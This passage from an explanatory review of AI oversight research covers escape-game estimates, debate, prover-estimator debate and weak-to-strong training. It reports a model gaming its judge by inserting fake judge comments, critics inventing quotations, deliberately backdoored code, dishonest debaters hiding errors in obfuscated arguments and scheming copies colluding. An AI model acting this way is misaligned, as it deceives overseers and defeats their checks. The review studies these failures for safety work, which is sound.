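| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Mainly the overseer | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The Wargames figure is close to the plain formula's 9% only by coincidence, because it comes from quite different fitted lines.

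The estimates also allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Engels and colleagues chose whatever number of stages gave the best odds. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and adding stages helps only when the game favours the overseer enough. Under the plain formula, two 200-point stages give 24% × 24%, or about 6%, which is worse than attempting the whole 400-point gap at once.

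None of these percentages should go into a safety plan. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no gap in the experiment reached 400 points, and the estimates assume the fitted lines stay straight beyond the tested range. All the Guards were AI models, and the Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better because more of their backdoors worked, and a working backdoor from a stronger model was no harder to spot. That result is mildly reassuring but may not hold for today's models.

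The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. These ratings also depend on human judgement, so they may stop tracking capability near the limit a developer wants to find. Tasks with known answers would make a better scale. The paper's measurement of both lines is worth repeating with a developer's own reviewers and model, because the results differ so much from task to task.

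### Where experts' answers already fail

Even the answers that experts supply for grading can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer that was hard to guess. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49. Graders had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists later found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case.

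If those answers had been part of a training run, the developer would have penalised the model for being correct. People were able to correct the mistakes because each problem had one right answer and the specialists could redo the calculation. But they looked again because Astra had disagreed with them. If a specialist and the model had made the same mistake, probably nobody would have noticed.

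Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale when physicists re-examined six popular physics tests. On three of them, the physicists reviewed 152 cases in which a model had apparently failed, and found the model at fault in only four. The rest were caused by faulty questions, wrong reference answers, or grading programs that didn't recognise a correct answer written in a different form. On CMT-Benchmark, an expert-written test of condensed matter physics, correcting the test raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 61% to 87%. Ansari and colleagues mostly looked for correct answers marked wrong, so they may have missed wrong answers marked correct. A developer measuring its reviewers could also count a reviewer as wrong for disagreeing with a faulty answer key.

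These results concern calculations. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists must first decide which questions are worth asking and make them calculable. They add that, in their experience, AI agents have poor taste in problems. So within one field, experts may already struggle to check a model's calculations but still be able to tell when it has chosen a dull question.

### What a proof checker replaces

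In mathematics, a program can do much of the judging. A mathematician, or increasingly an AI, writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The length of the proof and the skill of its author don't affect the check. This matters now that, as Chandra and colleagues note, AI agents have solved major open problems, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The limits of human evaluation may not matter for the narrow question of whether a proof follows.

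But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) warns that this statement may differ from the claim the author had in mind. According to *FaithSieve* (2026), a translation into Lean can drop an assumption, reverse an implication or weaken the conclusion, and the result may still be provable.

Such slips are common even among specialists. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand and reviewed each translation in depth. They then had AI models audit the results, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. The models also found that in another seven papers the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually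 a trivial one.

AI audits helped there, but they aren't sufficient. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalised statistical learning theory with AI, describes three wrong statements that the AI's own checks missed over several rounds. The AI kept trying to restructure the proofs until a person built counterexamples showing that the statements themselves were wrong.

For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a difficult result in quantum complexity theory. People, including an author of the original proof, then audited the statement and every definition it relied on. This audit is far less work than checking the whole proof, and people can still do it. *ProofVMM* (2026) cites criteria from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, which require that the formal theorem match a trusted statement and that an independent kernel accept the proof.

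Outside mathematics, the hard part is often stating what to prove. A developer could in principle prove that the billing program never shows a customer's record to anyone without permission. But someone would still have to define "record", "show" and "permission", and if they forgot that error logs contain customers' names, the names would leak despite a valid proof. Nobody has a formal statement of a claim such as "this model is aligned". A plan that relies on formal proof should therefore give two limits, one for the proofs and a lower one for the statements being proved.

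### Setting a threshold that may be wrong

A developer might object that any threshold it publishes now will be wrong, because it would be extrapolating from a few models to future ones, using planted errors that may be too easy and a capability scale that may break down. Its next model might also be unusually good at one task and poor at a similar one. These points are true, and the developer should expect to revise the threshold.

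Leaving the number out is worse, because human evaluation can then fail without anyone noticing. Suppose 20% of a model's billing programs are flawed and reviewers catch 80% of those, so they reject 16% of all programs. The next model's programs are flawed just as often, but the flaws are subtler and reviewers catch only 40% of them. Reviewers now reject 8% of all programs, so the model looks twice as reliable in the company's records. If the company published the catch rate and a date for the next test, that test would reveal the drop from 80% to 40%, along with any error in the original forecast.

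If the stated threshold is too high, staff may treat it as permission to rely on human review right up to that level, and feel safer than they would have with no number. The developer can reduce this risk by setting the threshold well below its best estimate of where human evaluation fails. It should also lower the threshold at once after a single bad test result, and raise it only after a new round of tests with errors planted by someone outside the company.

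## Scalable oversight by debate, decomposition and AI-assisted judging

Once a developer has found where its reviewers start to fail, it needs another way to judge work that is harder than they can handle. Scalable oversight keeps people as the judges but gives them an easier question than "is this output good?" In debate, a rival AI picks that question. In amplification and recursive reward modelling, people and their AI assistants break the task into parts.

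### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game:

1. Two AIs, usually copies of one model, receive a question and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, and each can attack anything the other has said.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most useful true information.
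4. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty.

Neither AI has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. After training, the developer can use the model's first answer and skip the debate. People couldn't judge every training debate, so a reward model would learn to predict their verdicts, as in RLHF.

One copy of the model defends the claim that no outsider can read customers' records in the 40,000-line billing program, and another copy attacks it. The critic could target the login page, the backups, the error logs or the invoice export, each of which has its own parts, so the possible arguments form a tree with thousands of branches. The critic picks one branch, arguing that the invoice export sends out files without checking who asked for them. The defender replies that every request has already passed a permission check. The critic says that requests from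 the mobile app skip it. The defender points to a line in the settings file that sends the app's requests through the same check, and the critic answers that this line covers only an old version of the app. The judge now only has to read one line and compare two version numbers.

The judge has seen a tiny part of the program, but the critic chose which part. If the critic is as capable as the defender and is trying to win, it will attack wherever it is most confident of finding a flaw. When that attack fails, the judge has some evidence that the other branches are sound. The scheme depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test.

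"AI Safety via Debate" first tested the method on a very simple task. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, whereas in most real arguments debaters can misstate the evidence.

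### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theoretical case for debate borrows from computational complexity, the study of what computers can solve within limits on time or memory. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that gives correct answers to simple questions in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The range of problems that H can settle depends on its role:

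| Role of the judge | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|
| Answers the question alone | P: a computer can solve them in polynomial time |
| Checks an answer from one AI | NP: a computer can check a solution in polynomial time |
| Rules on a debate whose length can grow with the question | PSPACE: a computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

Ordinary training on human approval corresponds to the second row. Debate reaches the third because, under perfect play, the first debater wins exactly when it has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, it has a further statement x₂, and so on, until H accepts the exchange about the question q:

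∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Formulas of this kind, with a polynomial number of steps, can express every problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE contains far harder problems than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose an AI claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent names a half whose count is wrong. They repeat this within that half, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the sums and test whether that number is prime. More generally, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if a debate can settle a problem, it can do so in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

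The theorem assumes that the judge never errs and that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. The opponent in the prime example has to know the true count for every range. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach it. They worry that people will reject a true argument because it contradicts what they already believe. People also make mistakes in simple checks, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes a separate error rate for the human checker.

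Perfect play may also be hard to reach through training. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both AIs learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again.

### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in the same year. As Irving and colleagues summarise it, the method relies on people being able to split a question that they can't answer:

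1. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones. For the billing program, these might be which functions read customers' records and whether each one checks permissions.
2. The AI answers the easier questions, which it may split again.
3. The person combines the answers.
4. Training teaches the AI to give the combined answer directly, so that it can help with harder questions in the next round.

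Further models learn to imitate the person's work in the first and third steps, because human time is scarce.

Amplification differs from debate mainly in who decides what to check. If nobody thinks to ask whether the program's error logs contain customers' names, amplification can miss that leak. In a debate, the critic earns a reward for raising it. Debate can also be much shorter. To establish the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, one AI names a place and the other can name a better one, while amplification would need about ten layers of pairwise comparisons. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification could gain the same advantage if the AI that writes the subquestions were rewarded for exposing inconsistencies.

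Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues also proposed in 2018, splits up the work of evaluation. A developer might first train an assistant to find inputs that crash a program, since people can easily check whether a program crashes. Reviewers would then use this assistant when they compare whole programs, and their better-informed choices would train the reward model for a more capable AI. That AI could then help with harder evaluations. Errors carry over from each stage to the next, so a blind spot in an early assistant could affect every later judgement.

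### The obfuscated-arguments problem

Splitting a false claim into parts helps only if someone can find the false part. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, described in 2020 how a debater can prevent this by spreading an argument over so many steps that neither side can locate the error. The problem had arisen spontaneously in debate experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest AI claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says of each one that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these ten statements is false but can't tell which without factoring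 the number, so it has to guess. If it guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range that has no factors, and the dishonest AI wins.

The same could happen with the billing program. A defender could divide its security claim into hundreds of statements about how functions interact, including a false one that neither copy can identify. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which would let them factor any number. Amplification has the same weakness.

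An earlier remedy required the defender to document why every part of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An honest debater can then win without extraordinary computing power, but the debaters can no longer go straight to the one point in dispute.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the short debate and change what the opponent has to do. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw, and only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

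1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator puts probabilities on them.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

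In each round, the prover gains or loses in proportion to the estimator's error, depending on whether the prover named the direction of the error correctly. In every round but the last, the error is the mismatch between the estimator's earlier probability and the probability implied by its new ones. The stakes rise each round, so the human judgement at the end counts for more than anything before it.

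Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into 60 steps, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator can reply that one step is false and that each has a 1-in-60 chance of being the false one. Whichever step the prover picks is probably true, but the estimator has already given it a 98% chance of being true. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by picking it, even though the estimator hasn't found the flaw.

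Unfortunately, the estimator could give the same reply to an honest prover whose 60 steps are all true. It would be wrong about the conclusion but off by less than two percentage points on any one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a stability condition. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

and ρ has to be small. An argument whose 60 steps must all be right has a ρ of 60. Now take the claim that most of 60 studies find a drug effective, when 40 of them do. Ten of those 40 studies would have to fail before the majority disappeared, which gives a ρ of 4. To deny the majority, an estimator would have to give the favourable studies an average chance of at least 25% of being wrong. An honest prover could easily profit from an error of that size.

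The main theorem shows that an honest prover who knows the answer to every subclaim and offers a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. It also shows that, for any prover, there is an estimator that limits the average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Training for reward should therefore favour correct answers. The limit doesn't require stability, so when an argument is unstable, the developer loses a useful answer but doesn't accept a false one.

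An argument's stability also affects how many debates training requires. With three rounds of splitting, a developer would need on the order of 64 debates to get a useful signal if ρ is 4, and over 200,000 if ρ is 60. The proof's bound on the compute the estimator needs also grows more than eightfold with each subclaim added to a split. The guarantee is therefore practical only for arguments that divide into a handful of parts at a time, and my 60-part examples would have to be split in several layers.

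The proof also leaves open how to train a good estimator. It shows that one exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. The theorem holds on average over many questions and still assumes that the person's judgement in the last round is correct. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability wrongly. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the results described here come from the corrected version of July 2026.

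### Experiments with human and AI judges

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer and no opponent argues against it. In many versions the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge is in a similar position to a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's advice. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

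In the same 2024 study, debate helped judges answer questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind, found much weaker benefits when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The second arrangement is closer to the problem of superhuman AI, because a reviewer of the billing program has all 40,000 lines and still can't tell what is wrong with them.

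Later experiments tested whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller for people with sceptical views, whose beliefs were more likely to be wrong, than for those with mainstream views.

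Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger test with 507 people across five set-ups. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers also tried AI judges without giving them any particular beliefs:

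| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate improved people's accuracy by 16 percentage points, while consultancy didn't help them. But guessing would have been right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy is still a poor basis for approving anything important. The 28% of verdicts in which judges were most confident after the debate were 75% accurate. These were lay judges reading short debates, and trained reviewers with more time might do much better.

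The results for AI judges matter because a developer would need AI judges, or a reward model, to judge most of its training debates. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but the drop for Gemma was too large to be. Adding more judges didn't reliably help. When several copies of the same model discussed a debate, copies in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than copies in an incorrect minority.

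*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer can check. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The study scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

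Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can test whether both conditions hold before relying on the method.

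One critique gave the judge most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This favours the simpler arrangement of an answer, a critique and a verdict, the kind of AI-assisted judging that OpenAI's bug-finding critics already provide. Rebuttals might still matter in training, where a critic has an incentive to learn to mislead the judge.

### Training with debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge scored it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them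 only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, it was inserting comments falsely presented as the judge's in about 90% of solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Without one, it peaked at 72.6%, while training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the small gain of two percentage points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

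But the critic learned to object to almost everything, even when it was told to confirm correct solutions, because only objections could win. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won nearly every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training teaches players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

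When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, accuracy fell and the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy, even though much of the argument was bad and the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

The researchers also instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction. This is mildly encouraging, but a model following a prompt is much easier to redirect than a scheming model. Two copies of a scheming model might both keep quiet about a flaw. Each copy can win the debate by exposing the other, but that only helps if the copies care about winning.

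### Where people still have to judge

In debate, people still decide the small claim at the end, write the instructions for judging, and determine whether an AI judge is good enough to replace them. This seems manageable for the billing program, because the dispute can end at a line of code, but many questions about AI safety have no such endpoint.

Bowkis and colleagues raised this objection in May 2026. Their example is judging how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about whether the next model is scheming. Debaters could narrow this to whether a model that researchers trained to deceive resembles one that learned to deceive by itself, but experts may still disagree about that. Existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each subtask, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this holds for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. They also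 object that current methods can't properly combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote this objection, also co-wrote the original debate proposal and prover-estimator debate. Splitting a task still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, so the objection isn't meant to rule out the method. Whether people judge the parts more accurately in alignment research is an open question.

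Prover-estimator debate is a partial answer. Its stability condition rejects conclusions that depend on many delicate judgements all being right, which is sensible when the judgements are fuzzy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs for the parts of an argument that need precision and debate for the rest. But stability only protects against small errors in the subclaims. If nearly all experts share a mistaken belief, as physicists once did about the aether, the last round of the debate will reward that belief. The paper lists systematic human error as a problem that still needs work.

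Using several judges may help when their mistakes differ, as the group votes in Carro and colleagues' experiment suggest. In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, a debater can also win by showing that a question is too hard to settle. That would be a safe result for a fuzzy safety question if the developer treated it as a reason to stop. But Irving and colleagues warn that people may not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't.

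A developer could reasonably name debate, or a single AI critique, as its method for finding security flaws in code somewhat beyond its reviewers' unaided ability. It could test the method on code with planted flaws, and stop relying on it once the critic no longer outperformed the judge or the judge stopped checking the critic's objections. The evidence doesn't support naming debate as the way to decide whether a much more capable successor is aligned. Kenton and colleagues' results come from maths problems with known answers, and they say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without known answers.

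## Training on weaker or easier supervision and relying on generalisation

Debate and related methods try to improve the judge. A developer can instead train the model only on work that the existing judges can assess, and rely on it to generalise, which means carrying the intended behaviour over to work they can't assess. Every trained model has to generalise to some extent, because new requests rarely match the training data exactly, but here it also has to generalise to work that people can't check.

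For the 40,000-line billing program, a developer could try this in three ways:

- In weak-to-strong training, the judge is poor. Reviewers label whole programs as secure or insecure and get many of them wrong, and the developer trains a more capable model on those labels anyway.
- In easy-to-hard training, the tasks are simpler. Reviewers label only programs of a few hundred lines, which they can judge correctly, and the developer hopes the model will apply the same standard to long ones.
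- In unsupervised elicitation, nobody supplies labels. The model labels the programs itself, and an algorithm searches for the set of labels that fit together best by the model's own lights.

All three assume that the model already knows more than its supervisors. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some idea of whether the code is secure, so training may only have to get it to report what it knows.

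### OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment

In 2023 there was no superhuman language model for people to supervise, so OpenAI's Superalignment team used a small model to stand in for the people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples, mistakes included. This is the weak supervisor.
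2. Train a much larger model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to estimate the best it could do. This is the strong ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 80% of the time after training on the supervisor's labels and 90% after training on correct answers. The PGR is 20/30, or 0.67. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Even with a PGR of 1, the model in this example would be wrong 10% of the time.

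The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. Results varied a lot by task:

| Task | PGR with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, such as ethics and common sense | Often above 0.5 for the largest models, but about 0.25 with the weakest supervisor | Rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own answers, which raised 0.25 to nearly 0.8 |
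| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Training a series of medium-sized models in between |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training the model on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

The strong models beat their supervisors in almost every case, which is surprising because the training rewarded them for copying the supervisors' answers. But the results were worst on predicting people's preferences. This is what the reward model does in RLHF, so it is the closest of these tasks to real alignment training. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and presented their improvements as proofs of concept.

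PGR is also limited as evidence for a safety plan because a developer can't calculate it on the tasks for which it needs the method. The ceiling comes from training on correct answers, and measuring any of the three accuracies requires an answer key. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a footnote. They add that they checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language benchmarks for later.

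### Choosing which weak labels to trust

The best recent results come from discarding labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate the chance that a weak model's answer is correct, based on the weak model's internal activity. They then trained the strong model only on the answers with the highest estimates.

On science and general-knowledge questions, a weak model with 43.1% accuracy supervised a larger one that scored 73.8% before training. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the larger model only to 74.7%. Training on the trusted labels raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct answers. The method also worked in competition mathematics, where supervision from a model that solved about 4% of the problems raised a stronger model from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% when it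 trained on correct answers.

PGR can also overstate how well a method works, as in the general-knowledge results. Random weak labels achieved a PGR of 0.83 by the formula above, but the larger model would have scored 0.81 with no training, because it was already far better than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement over the untrained model. On that measure, the random labels achieved 12% of the possible gain and the trusted labels achieved 96%. A developer that reports PGR should also report the untrained model's score.

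Trust scores still require some correct answers, because the small network must first be trained on a labelled dataset. It transferred well to new datasets in the same format, but less well when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also uses the supervisor's internal activity as input, and a developer has nothing comparable to give it when the supervisor is a person.

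Other gains have also failed to carry over to new settings. Anthropic reported that its AI researchers raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 on small models, but their best method produced no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Easy-to-hard training avoids bad labels by using only tasks that people can judge. In an encouraging early result, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Easy data can even be better, because hard questions are expensive to label and their labels contain more mistakes.

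Later work with finer measurements is less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) split each of six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, based on how thousands of language models had done on the questions. They trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap grew, and across large gaps it sometimes made models worse. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on hard problems produced better models than training on easier ones, whatever the difficulty of the test.

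These studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures such as school grade, but Kordi and colleagues found that such measures poorly predict which tasks are hard for models. Some tasks that people can't judge may therefore be easy for the model, so it could have less far to generalise. But a developer can't use how hard a task looks to its staff to estimate how far the model must generalise.

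The studies also measure whether a model gets more answers right, while a safety plan needs honesty or caution to carry over. These might carry over more easily if the model already has the relevant knowledge, and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) offer a hint of this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true from false in very simple statements about which thing is larger. They then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it did so only 67% of the time.

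### Elicitation without labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with outside labels altogether. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a model a set of claims and looks for the true-or-false labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. Take the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Labelling both true fits a concept the model already has, so each label helps it predict the other. The penalty for contradictions prevents trivial solutions, such as labelling every claim true. ICM starts from a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, fixes any contradictions,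 and usually keeps a change only if the score rises. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

| Task | Accuracy after training on reference labels | Accuracy after training on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% |

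The reference labels were correct answers in the first three rows and ordinary human judgements in the last. The blog task is especially relevant because people scored only about 60% on it, so ICM brought out an ability that its human judges lacked.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It matched an assistant trained with human labels on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. But the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, which presumably learned from human judgements too, so the test can't show that the assistant would behave well where those judgements fail.

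Attempts to reproduce ICM have gone badly. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of ICM's inventors, used the published code with settings that the original team confirmed. On the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing. As in debate training, a developer without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop.

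The same group found that much simpler methods came close to ICM's published results. On the maths and helpfulness tasks, training on the model's first guesses with contradictions removed almost matched them. This supports the claim that models can improve without outside labels, but also suggests that these benchmarks are a weak test. With over ten times as many examples, training on correct answers gained about ten more percentage points, while the simple label-free methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to near-random accuracy.

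### What the model may learn instead

A strong model may learn to predict its supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. If reviewers always miss leaks through the billing program's error logs, the rule "approve what a reviewer would approve" fits their labels better than "approve what is secure", so training favours it. Burns and colleagues saw a version of this when the gap between models was large. The strong model's accuracy rose, then fell during the first pass through the training data as it began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also gives theoretical reasons against training for too long on weak labels.

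In OpenAI's experiment, however, larger models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its simplified mathematical model, a student inherits only the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A small model's mistakes may look like noise to a larger one. This is less reassuring when the supervisors are people. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and are very good at predicting what people will think, so they can probably represent human errors well. Burns and colleagues list this as one reason their results may be too optimistic.

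A model trained without labels can't copy a supervisor, but it may settle on the wrong concept. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. That failure is harmless, since no method could know a preference the developer hadn't communicated. The more worrying case is when the model has the right concept but another one stands out more.

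Canavan and colleagues tested this with political statements whose factual accuracy was known. They asked for labels based on accuracy, but nearly all their methods, including the easy-to-hard probe, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth. In maths problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' scores by over ten percentage points. The methods were also too confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the same group's summary, one method marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

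*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of these methods that helps explain such failures. It finds that they work when the model's initial training has given it a good picture of the data. If a model had been trained only on nineteenth-century physics, these methods would presumably favour the false belief that the aether exists, because that belief would fit well with everything else the model had learned.

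Canavan and colleagues tried adding some correct labels from easy tasks to rule out the wrong concepts. They also tried combining many different probes in the hope that one of them would track the truth. Some combinations of probes avoided the political confusion, but none worked reliably across the tests. They didn't try weak-to-strong training or methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better.

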